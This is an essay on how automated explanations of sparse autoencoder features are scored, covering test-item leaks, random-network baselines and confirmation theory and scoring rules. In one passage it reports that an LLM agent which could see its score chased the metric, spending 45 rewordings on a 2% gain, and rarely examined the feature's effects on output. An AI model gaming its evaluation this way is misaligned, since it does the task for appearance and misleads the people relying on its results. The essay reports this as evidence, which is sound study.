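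Low clarity scores are partly due to the explainer. With revised prompts and cleaner data, Puri and colleagues raised clarity from 0.43 for Neuronpedia's explanations to 0.57 on the same autoencoder. Clarity was 0.61 with GPT-4o as the explainer and 0.39 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Increasing the number of example passages from 5 to 50 helped only a little. Larger autoencoders gave lower scores regardless of the explainer, possibly because they split concepts so finely that the differences are hard to put into words.

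The same study looked at a published set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score had barely better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity, so selecting by simulation score helped very little. Purity falls when a description is broad, because many passages that fit it then have low activations, but also when the neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Puri and colleagues mostly suspect the second cause.

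*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer on feedback from activations, reports two errors in Neuronpedia's descriptions of features. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The feature responds to code in the programming language Dart, including a package called Flutter. Neuronpedia described the other as third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases come from a paper promoting a rival explainer, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

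### Test items that give away the answer

A reader can also score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features and asked how well a rule could score using only the position and number of the marks on each passage, without the explanation or the text.

The answer follows from how the software builds the items. It cuts each passage where the feature fires to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of these passages. It then marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In passages where the feature does not fire, the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random number generator that it resets to the same starting point each time. It therefore marks the same positions in every such passage, and almost never the ninth token.

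| How the answer is chosen | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| By the number of marks alone | 0.969 |
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |

Counting the marks helps separate firing from non-firing passages because non-firing passages have more of them, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on non-firing passages were instead placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The count rule does not depend on where the marks fall.

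Chen also derives a limit for any such rule. If TV is the total variation distance between the mark patterns on firing and non-firing passages (0 when the patterns are equally common in both groups, 1 when they never overlap), then

best possible balanced accuracy = ½(1 + TV).

If the tester draws the marks for both groups in the same way, TV is zero and no rule based on marks can score above 0.5. Chen proposed this repair but did not test it.

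Other pipelines have similar leaks. The current version of delphi always marks the same position in non-firing passages, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. The explainer has also already seen 10 of delphi's 50 test passages. OpenAI's simulation data lists the top five passages first. Predicting "active" throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used it.

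In Chen's analysis, a prediction that gives every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288 on OpenAI's data, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage. This matters for broad explanations because a description of a general topic may be enough to tell the five top passages from the five random ones. Doing so raises the correlation even if the reader cannot tell which tokens have high activations.

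To check whether explanations affect the scores at all, Chen built a test less prone to these leaks. It covered 49 features and used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. The main reader was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. With the right explanations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations. When Chen shuffled the explanations among features, the correlation fell to 0.013. For an open Llama model with eight billion parameters, the correlation was 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

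So the explanations help a reader, but the shuffled control is a weak test. A shuffled explanation usually describes something unrelated to the neuron, such as "teapot" for a lizard neuron, and a broad explanation would easily beat it.

Chen did not show that the leaks change which features look best. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text, but the two sets also differ in length and composition. The feature rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.732. A test Chen specified in advance did not find that the cue reordered the features, though with one reader and 49 features, it could have missed a partial reordering.

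It is also unclear whether the language models on Neuronpedia used the cue. For each model, the pattern of marks pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items, and the models usually got those right. But their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the number of marks was more revealing. A small model that Chen trained on the stored passages is more concerning, because it scored 0.526 with explanations and the same design scored 0.438 when trained without them. Training a reader on such data can therefore produce one that relies little on the explanation.

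The main defect is in the test items, which inflate scores for specific and vague explanations alike. Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Other settings do affect rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text and of example passages moved scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and changed which features scored highest.

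### Good scores from untrained networks

Another check is to run the whole procedure where there should be nothing interesting to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

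- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the explanations, and used AUC on fuzzing as the main score. In the control, the score stayed near 0.5, as expected when a token has no consistent effect on the network. The other four versions scored about the same in many settings, and their curves overlapped on the largest model. The four differed more on small models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model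 and a random one.

Heap and colleagues explain the result by measuring how many different tokens each feature fires on. In the random networks, features tended to fire on one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features still had good explanations. A random network processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "small" or "papers" even if the network has learned nothing, and it is very easy to predict when such a feature will fire.

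The explanations may still be correct. If "Fires on the word 'papers'" describes a feature exactly, it deserves its high score. But a high average is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. On this reading, the study shows that the score favours simple surface patterns, and it provides little evidence about breadth.

The individual features that Heap and colleagues print give more evidence on this question. The first four rows below come from the largest trained model, whose 16 printed features scored between 0.625 and 0.993. The last row comes from the control.

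| What the feature fired on in the passages shown | Explanation, abridged | Fuzzing AUC |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" | The colour "black" | 0.993 |
| Names such as Kreikas, Kreber and Kregen | Words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return | 0.961 |
| "Slaughtered", and the place name Slaughtneil | Words with a violent connotation, including "assault" | 0.841 |
| Mentions of Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words, often function words or prefixes | 0.713 |
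| No visible pattern | Various tokens, including articles, conjunctions and nouns | 0.497 |

The second explanation is wrong about the meaning and would cover "return" and "renew", yet it scored 0.961. A marked fragment of "Kreber" looks enough like "Re" for the reader to say yes, and the non-firing passages probably had few marks on words such as "return". The last row shows that the scoring doesn't reward extreme vagueness. An explanation that covers nearly everything doesn't help the reader tell passages apart, so it scores no better than guessing. The broad explanations that score high are still roughly right about where the feature fires.

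Two later studies used different baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts labelled by people, then changes one attribute of an image to see whether the matching feature responds. Of the measures it tested, only its own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

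### Experts who scored below the standard pipeline

If the scores track quality, more careful investigation should raise them. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a more careful investigation that did not raise the scores. They first read delphi's explanations of 50 Gemma 2 features and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were false, and three were unclear or far too long.

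They then built an agent, a language model with tools for running its own experiments. It could write sentences that should or should not activate a feature, look at both weak and strong activations, turn the feature up during text generation, and revise its explanation. Human interpretability researchers described the same features with similar tools on Neuronpedia. The table shows average scores on 27 features. The embedding score measures whether a small language model places the explanation closer to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

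| Author of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent could see the score while it worked, and it often tried to raise the score instead of investigating the feature. On one feature it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation for a gain of 2%. It rarely examined a feature's effect on the output, because doing so did not improve its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and delphi.

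Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all the methods may be near a ceiling because many features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call the evidence for this weak. A ceiling could explain why the agent did not beat delphi, but not why the humans scored so far below delphi. On the five features whose activation was most concentrated on a single token, which should be the easiest to describe, the humans averaged 70.0% and delphi 89.5%.

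One of those 27 features shows what may have happened. The explanation from delphi, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Every passage containing "so far" fits both explanations, so a competent reader should have done about as well with the second. The most likely cause is the reader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when Parkhamchuk and Payne used it. Van der Ben and colleagues note that earlier work also found lower detection and fuzzing scores when the reader was a smaller model.

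The humans were also writing for a different purpose. They were asked for edge cases, clear limits and effects on the model's output, none of which helps answer a yes-or-no question about a passage. One human wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That may be the best account of what the feature does, but it scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

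None of this proves that the human explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own criteria, but did not test whether another person could use them to predict the features. One human explanation scored about 30% on detection, well below guessing, although its author found it accurate in manual tests. The reader may have been confused, or the explanation may have been misleading. In 2024, EleutherAI reported that explanations by language models and by humans were similar, so the gap may depend heavily on what the humans were asked to write.

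The study gives only mixed evidence that the scores reward broad explanations. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, but the equally broad "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68% for another. A clearer defect is that precise conditions can lower a score when the reader applies them badly, so an explainer trained on such a score would learn to omit them.

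### Scoring features without explaining them

A low score can mean a bad explanation or a feature that nobody could explain. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers tell these apart. The tool compares explanations from three language models on three scores. A person then sorts some of the features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Features that aren't well explained fall into four categories. In two, the problem is the explanation, which missed either a shared spelling pattern or a shared context. In the other two, the problem is the autoencoder, because the feature fires on unrelated things or because two features divide one concept arbitrarily. Broad explanations would mostly fall under missed context or missed spelling. Agreement between the three language models is only a rough guide because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge,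 the models may share biases.

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that every explanation depends on arbitrary choices, such as the prompt and the number of examples, and that a feature can have a recognisable pattern that no short sentence captures. They therefore leave out explanations and define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that do not.

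In their main test, a person or a model sees five passages with marked tokens. The feature fires on four of them, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and the task is to find the one where it doesn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

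Across features, the human results correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, so detection seems to be a poor guide to whether a feature has a visible pattern. A feature that scores well on the new test but badly on detection may need a better explanation or a better reader.

The method produces no description of the feature, so it cannot catch an explanation that is too broad. An auditor who wants to know whether a model registered a request to stop needs words to search for and a claim to check, and a score of 80% on finding the odd passage provides neither. The test may also be easy to pass with only a broad idea of the feature, because the fifth passage is drawn from passages that activate other features and will seldom be a hard negative.

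## Why does saying more make a claim less probable?

Better test items would expose many loose explanations, but a researcher would still have to choose among those that survive. Choosing the one most likely to be true favours vague explanations even when the tests are perfect, because a claim that says less has fewer ways of being wrong. Philosophers of science argued about the same problem with scientific theories through the 1950s, in confirmation theory, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. They were thinking of things like planets and ravens, so applying their results to network features goes beyond what they proposed.

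### A two-line proof

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E comes in, also known as the prior. P(H|E) is its probability afterwards, the posterior. Suppose H₁ entails H₂, meaning that H₂ must be true whenever H₁ is. Then:

- H₂ is true either together with H₁ or without it, so P(H₂|E) = P(H₁|E) + P(H₂ and not H₁|E).
- No probability is negative, so P(H₂|E) ≥ P(H₁|E).

Whatever the evidence, H₂ is at least as probable as H₁, even if H₁ does well in testing. In the extreme case, "the feature either fires or doesn't" has a probability of 1, so no informative description can be more probable.

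Take three claims about the "stop" feature:

- every firing is on "stop" after "don't" or "won't";
- every firing is on "stop";
- every firing is on a word about halting.

Each claim in the list entails the next, so each is at least as probable as the one before it. The order reverses for claims that the feature fires on every word of some kind. "The feature fires on every word about halting" entails "the feature fires on every 'stop'", so the broader description says more and is more likely to be false.

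Recall tests the claim that the description covers every firing, and precision tests the claim that the feature fires on everything the description covers. If an explanation makes both claims, as Huang and colleagues assumed, neither the broad nor the narrow version entails the other, so the proof doesn't show which is more probable.

A hedge that only weakens a claim can never make it less probable, however one reads the explanation, because the original claim entails the hedged one. For example, "always" entails "usually", and "on this word" entails "on this word or sometimes on others".

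### How much a claim says

The content of a claim is how much it rules out. In the early 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked out two ways to measure it:

cont(H) = 1 − P(H)

inf(H) = −log₂ P(H)

Cont and inf both rise as the prior falls. A claim with a prior of 0.5 has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. With a prior of 0.05, cont is 0.95 and inf is 4.3 bits.

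An independent detail adds the same number of bits to any claim, but it adds little to cont when the claim is already improbable. For example, if an independent claim of probability 0.1 is added to the claim with a prior of 0.05, the probabilities multiply to 0.005. The bits therefore add, rising from 4.3 to 7.6, while cont, which can't exceed 1, rises only from 0.95 to 0.995.

### Popper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel

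Because claims that say more are less probable, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* that "a high probability cannot be one of the aims of science". In his view, scientists want theories that say a lot, not "highly probable trivialities". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, he wanted scientists to propose bold hypotheses, meaning ones with many observable consequences, test them severely, and keep each one for as long as it survives.

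Carnap had used P(H|E) as his "degree of confirmation". In a 1954 article, Popper called it a serious error to equate the two, and Michalos, in *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, lists John Maynard Keynes and Hans Reichenbach as the other presumed offenders. Popper offered his own measure, which he came to call the degree of corroboration. Kuipers (1999), in *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences*, gives it as

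C(H,E) = [P(E|H) − P(E)] / [P(not H) · P(E|H) + P(E)].

The numerator is positive if H makes the evidence more probable. The denominator keeps the score between −1, for a refuted hypothesis, and 1. The highest score that any evidence can give H is 1 − P(H), which is the content of H. The hypothesis "the feature fires on some English text", with a prior of perhaps 0.99, could therefore never score more than 0.01.

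However, Kuipers points out that when two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Popper's measure gives the more probable one a higher score. Suppose two hypotheses both entail a result that had a probability of 0.2. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 would score 0.73, and one with a prior of 0.01 would score 0.67. The less probable hypothesis has a higher maximum score, but reaches it only with more surprising evidence. Kuipers notes that Popper's informal remarks sometimes suggest the opposite, but that Popper knew of this consequence and seems to have accepted it.

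Carnap replied to his critics by separating two meanings of "confirmation". *Firmness* is how probable a hypothesis H is given the evidence E, written P(H|E). *Increase in firmness* is how much the evidence raised that probability. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, call these absolute and incremental confirmation and illustrate the difference with a medical test. A positive result clearly raises the probability that a patient has the disease, but that probability may still be low because a false positive is more likely. Evidence can also be irrelevant to a hypothesis that is already almost certain, in which case the hypothesis stays very probable but the evidence adds nothing.

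Carnap set out this distinction in 1962, in a new preface to his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Kuipers credits Popper's arguments with convincing Carnap that real confirmation is an increase in probability. This may overstate the change, since Huber (2007) points out in *Assessing theories, Bayes style* that the book also has a section on evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability. Carnap had both ideas but used the same name for them.

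Bar-Hillel had said much the same within months of Popper's article. He thought Carnap had made no serious error and called the problem a "verbal one", because Popper and Carnap meant different things by the same phrase. Popper rejected this view in *'Content' and 'Degree of Confirmation'* (1955). He was unlikely to accept it, since the preface to his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) opens with a motto in which Kant says, in effect, that long disputes in philosophy are never about mere words.

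Bar-Hillel was right about the mathematics, because both sides agreed that a claim's probability falls as its content rises. But the choice between firmness and increase in firmness matters to anyone who needs a single number to rank hypotheses or train a model, because the two measures can rank different hypotheses first.

### One example, several measures

Suppose the same test results raise the probability of a broad claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of a specific claim from 0.05 to 0.6. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9.

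| Measure | Calculation | Broad claim | Specific claim | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | as given | 0.90 | 0.60 | Broad |
| Difference | posterior − prior | 0.40 | 0.55 | Specific |
| Ratio | posterior / prior | 1.8 | 12 | Specific |
| Odds ratio | posterior odds / prior odds | 9 | 28.5 | Specific |
| Odds difference | posterior odds − prior odds | 8 | 1.4 | Broad |
| Popper's corroboration | formula above | 0.42 | 0.89 | Specific |

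The broad claim has the higher posterior, but the specific claim scores higher on most measures of increase. The exception is the odds difference, one of the many measures that Hájek and Joyce list. Odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so claims that were already fairly probable can get large scores on this measure. Switching from firmness to increase is therefore not enough to remove the preference for broad claims.

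The ratio and the difference agree in this example but can come apart. A claim that goes from 0.001 to 0.012 also has a ratio of 12, although it is still almost 99% likely to be false. Its difference is only 0.011. The ratio ignores where a claim ends up, while the difference can be large only if the posterior is high and the prior was low. (The logarithm of the ratio is also the gain in a forecaster's logarithmic score if the claim turns out to be true.)

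Other measures differ on which evidence is stronger. Hájek and Joyce imagine a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and consider the hypothesis that Ellen, a randomly chosen resident, is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist raises the probability by 0.008, from 0.992 to 1, and so does learning that she is a Catholic.

But one can also compare the hypothesis's probability if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false. If Ellen is not a Baptist, only 2 of the 10 remaining residents are non-Buddhists, so the probability that she is not a Buddhist is 0.2 instead of 1, a gap of 0.8. If she is not a Catholic, that probability is still 0.992, so the gap is again about 0.008.

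Philosophers disagree about which measure is best. Hájek and Joyce report that Peter Milne argues for the ratio, and that Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson argue for the odds ratio. Joyce thinks the measures suit different questions and do not compete. Some of these disputes don't matter for comparing explanations on one set of test results. The gap in the Ellen example equals the ordinary difference divided by the probability that the evidence is false. That divisor is the same for every explanation, so both measures rank them in the same order.

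### Paying for content and charging for error

Like high probability, maximum content is the wrong target, because a contradiction has more content than any other claim. "The feature fires on every 'stop' and never fires on 'stop'" has a probability of 0, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. A long invented description scores almost as well. Content measures how much we would learn from a claim if it were true, so a sensible score also has to depend on whether the claim is true.

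One solution is to treat the choice of a hypothesis as a gamble. Someone who accepts H receives its content, 1 − P(H), if H is true. If H is false, they lose P(H), which is the content of the opposite claim, "not H", that they should have accepted. After seeing the evidence, the expected payoff is

P(H|E) · (1 − P(H)) − (1 − P(H|E)) · P(H)

= P(H|E) − P(H|E)P(H) − P(H) + P(H|E)P(H)

= P(H|E) − P(H).

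So the difference measure is the expected content gained by accepting H. In the example, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55 for the specific claim and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the broad one. A claim that cannot be false has an expected gain of zero because it has no content. A contradiction also has an expected gain of zero, because it is never true and the loss from accepting it is P(H) = 0.

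The payoffs are the same as those of a betting ticket that costs P(H) and pays 1 if H is true. The prior, P(H), is the fair price before the evidence, so the ticket has a positive expected profit only if the evidence has raised the probability of H above P(H). A vague claim has a high prior, so its ticket is expensive and leaves little room for profit.

Huber's account shows that Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi, and Jaakko Hintikka and Juhani Pietarinen, whom writers on this topic often credit together, did not all propose the same rule. In 1960, Hempel suggested choosing hypotheses by expected content, but he counted only the content that a hypothesis H adds to the evidence E, and he subtracted as much for an error as he added for a success. The expected value of accepting H is then a positive amount multiplied by 2P(H|E) − 1. Under this rule, one accepts whichever of H and "not H" is more probable,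 so high probability is again the goal.

Hintikka and Pietarinen noticed in 1966 that the loss for accepting a false hypothesis H should be the content of "not H". With Hempel's measure of content, this correction makes the expected payoff zero for every hypothesis. They therefore measured content as 1 − P(H), without reference to the evidence, and got an expected payoff of P(H|E) − P(H).

Levi had used similar reasoning in papers from 1961 and 1963. His 1967 book measured content as 1 − P(H|E), which also gives a payoff of zero with these rewards and losses. He told Huber in 2003 that he had come to favour 1 − P(H). The idea of an expected payoff therefore goes back to Hempel and Levi, but Hintikka and Pietarinen derived the difference measure in this form.

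### Huber's theory and its critics

Huber generalises the compromise. He says that a good theory is both true and informative, and traces the conflict between these aims to Hempel's 1945 work on confirmation. Hempel considered several rules that seemed reasonable, including these:

- Evidence confirms whatever it entails.
- If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it.

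Together, these rules imply that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Let E be "the feature fired on 'stop'" and H be "the moon is made of cheese". E entails "E or H", so E confirms "E or H". H also entails "E or H", so by the rule about stronger hypotheses, E confirms H. Hempel gave up that rule. Carnap thought Hempel had mixed up different concepts of confirmation. Huber's more charitable view is that Hempel wanted hypotheses to be both probable and informative, and saw that no single yes-or-no relation could serve both aims.

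Huber therefore combines a measure of plausibility, such as P(H|E), and a measure of informativeness, such as 1 − P(H), into a score that must meet two conditions. *Continuity* requires that a more informative hypothesis score higher if it is only slightly less plausible. *Demarcation* requires that a claim with maximal informativeness and no plausibility, such as a contradiction, score the same as one with maximal plausibility and no informativeness, such as a tautology. Adding the two measures and subtracting 1 meets both conditions and gives the difference measure again.

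He compares choosing a theory to buying wine, where it rarely makes sense to buy either the cheapest bottle or the best one regardless of price.

Huber also proves that if accumulating evidence can eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, then in almost every world a score that meets his conditions will, from some point on, rank every true hypothesis above every false one. This excludes claims that are true or false by logic alone. Among true hypotheses, the score will rank stronger ones above the weaker ones they entail.

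The odds ratio lacks this guarantee. Suppose the probability of a stronger claim rises from 0.3 to 0.99, and that of a weaker claim it entails rises from 0.4 to 0.995. Both claims are now almost certain, so the stronger one is better to have. The difference measure scores the stronger claim higher (0.69 against 0.595), but the odds ratio scores it lower (231 against 299).

Several philosophers would reject parts of this theory. Levi, for example, requires that two theories get the same score if they are equivalent given the evidence and background knowledge, which would make all refuted theories equally bad. Huber replies that physics has made progress even though most of its interesting theories have turned out to be false, so some refuted theories must be better than others.

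This part of Huber's theory suits physics better than feature explanations. On the difference measure, the broad claim in the example would score −0.5 if the tests refuted it, and the specific claim only −0.05. A false description with a prior of 0.001 would lose just 0.001. The measure therefore barely penalises false detail, although relying on such a description might harm an audit far more than the small penalty suggests.

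Kuipers instead objects that when two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the difference gives more credit to the one that was more probable at the start, because it equals P(H) × (ratio − 1). He prefers the ratio, which gives them equal credit, and uses the posterior to decide which hypothesis to accept.

Huber acknowledges that his theorem doesn't cover how a score behaves before the decisive point, and that nobody can recognise that point when it comes. He calls it a serious flaw that the result covers only "almost every" world, though he thinks other frameworks could avoid this. He also has a stricter, yes-or-no test of whether a hypothesis is acceptable. Its probabilistic version requires a posterior of at least 0.5, which he concedes examples from science hardly ever reach.

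### Tacking on an irrelevant claim

Someone can also game a score that rewards content by tacking an irrelevant claim onto a good hypothesis. General relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so the orbit confirms the theory. The orbit should not confirm "general relativity is true and there is life on Mars", but on many accounts of confirmation it does, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call this the tacking problem.

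Suppose we add a claim X, with probability 0.1, to the specific hypothesis from the example. X is independent of the hypothesis and the evidence, so the prior and the posterior each fall to a tenth of their previous values.

| Measure | Specific claim | Specific claim and X | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Posterior | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.40 |
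| Ratio | 12 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio | 28.5 | 12.7 | 9 |
| Popper's corroboration | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The ratio doesn't change, because the factor of 0.1 cancels, and Popper's measure barely falls. The padded claim still scores higher than the broad one on both of these measures and on the odds ratio, even though it is now 94% likely to be false. The difference drops to 0.055, which puts the padded claim well below the other two claims.

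In a feature explanation, X might be "especially in dialogue" at the end of an otherwise correct description of the "stop" feature. If no test passage depends on whether the text is dialogue, the results give no evidence about that phrase. An explainer could add such phrases without lowering its score on the ratio, but each one would lower its score on the difference unless it was certain to be true.

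Kuipers accepts the unchanged ratio because the padded hypothesis predicted the evidence just as well, so in his view it deserves as much confirmation. Its low posterior then prevents anyone from accepting it. This is consistent, but it requires both the ratio and the posterior, and it fails if people rank explanations by the ratio alone. The difference also has a weakness. Because 0.055 is above zero, the evidence slightly confirms the padded claim as a whole, although nobody has learned anything about X.

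In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes redefines confirmation to deal with this. On his account, evidence "really confirms" a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of the whole hypothesis and of every part of its content. Mercury's orbit doesn't make life on Mars more probable, so it doesn't really confirm the combined claim.

He illustrates the idea with a mother, June, whose daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam. June's secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved, because this makes it more probable that both passed. If each daughter had an even chance of passing, independently of the other, the probability that both passed has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability that Sophie passed has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. The news supports the claim that both passed only by raising the probability that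 Laura passed, from 1/2 to 2/3.

The definition depends on what counts as a part. If every logical consequence of H counted, almost nothing would pass the test, because H entails "H or not E", and learning E makes that statement less probable unless E makes H certain. Gemes therefore excludes a consequence if H also has a stronger one that uses only the same elementary statements. For example, "Laura passed or Sophie passed" is not a part of "both passed", because "Laura passed" is a stronger consequence and uses no other elementary statements.

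Gemes also describes how evidence can support a general claim without providing any information about untested cases. Suppose half the people in a room are men and half are women, and the hypothesis is that everyone is wearing a dress. Seeing a woman named Jane in a dress makes the hypothesis more probable because it removes one possible exception, but it gives no reason to think the men are wearing dresses. Gemes calls this "content-cutting" because the evidence settles part of the claim and leaves the rest as doubtful as before.

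Feature tests can have the same defect. Suppose an explanation says that a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but every test passage where it fires contains "don't". Good results would make the whole explanation more probable, but they might barely raise the probability of the part about "won't". By Gemes's standard, they would not really confirm the explanation unless they also made that part more probable.

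John Earman objected that this standard is too strict for large theories. No single experiment supports every part of quantum mechanics, yet physicists say that experiments confirm it. But if confirming some part of a theory is enough, confirmation is too easy again. Earman's example uses the word "grue", which in one common version applies to things that are green if observed before 2000 and blue otherwise. Green emeralds observed in 1994 would then confirm part of the theory that all emeralds are grue.

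Gemes replies that a broad theory does need broad evidence. When people say an experiment confirms a theory, they usually mean it supports one of the theory's core claims. He also denies that "all emeralds observed before 2000 are grue" is a proper part of the grue theory, because "all emeralds are grue" is stronger and uses no new terms.

That reply seems to depend on the choice of words. If someone states the theory in terms of "green", "blue" and "before 2000", the claim that early emeralds are green looks like a separate part again. The standard's strictness is less of a problem for explanations of features, which are usually a sentence or two long and have few parts to check. But the standard only determines whether evidence confirms a claim, not how strongly, so it could reject padded explanations but a researcher would still need a measure to rank the others.

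### Where the prior comes from

All the measures of content and increase need a prior, and it is often unclear what that prior should be. Popper argued that universal laws have a probability of zero. If he was right, every universal law has a content of 1, so we cannot use content to distinguish them. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2012) argues that his measure of corroboration is then inapplicable.

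Kuipers had defended it on this point. The usual definition of P(E|H) divides by P(H), so it fails when P(H) is zero, but he thinks P(E|H) can still make sense. For example, the hypothesis that a coin's chance of landing heads is exactly 0.5 may have a prior of zero, since 0.5 is one of infinitely many possible values, but the hypothesis still gives a definite probability for any sequence of throws.

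A description of a feature can avoid this extreme by making a claim about a limited collection of text. It still needs a numerical probability, and Kuipers doubts that such numbers usually correspond to anything in the world or in a scientist's head. He would use them only to reach general conclusions, such as that surprising successes confirm a hypothesis more than expected ones do.

Rankings of individual explanations can depend on the exact figures. The evidence in the main example multiplied the odds of the specific claim by 28.5. If that claim's prior had been 0.02 instead of 0.05, the same evidence would have raised its probability to only 0.37. That is an increase of 0.35, so the broad claim, with an increase of 0.40, would rank higher.

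## What do strictly proper scoring rules reward?

One way around the missing prior is to score predictions about test passages instead of the description itself. A reader uses the description to state the probability that the feature fires on each passage, and the tester checks whether it did. These predictions are usually compared with the base rate, the share of passages on which the feature fires, which anyone can count. Meteorologists worked out how to grade such probabilities, partly because forecasters were hedging. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by predicting something they didn't expect because it would score better. He wanted a score that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

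### Making honesty the best policy

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q can't expect a better score by stating anything else. It is strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review, gives these definitions.

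The two best-known strictly proper rules are easiest to compare as penalties, where lower is better. Let p be the stated probability that the feature fires, and let y be 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't.

- Brier penalty: (y − p)²
- Logarithmic penalty: −log₂ p if the feature fires, and −log₂(1 − p) if it doesn't

Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic rule in a 1951 lecture, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), where he also mentioned its connection with information theory.

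It takes one line of algebra to show that the Brier rule is strictly proper. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first term is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

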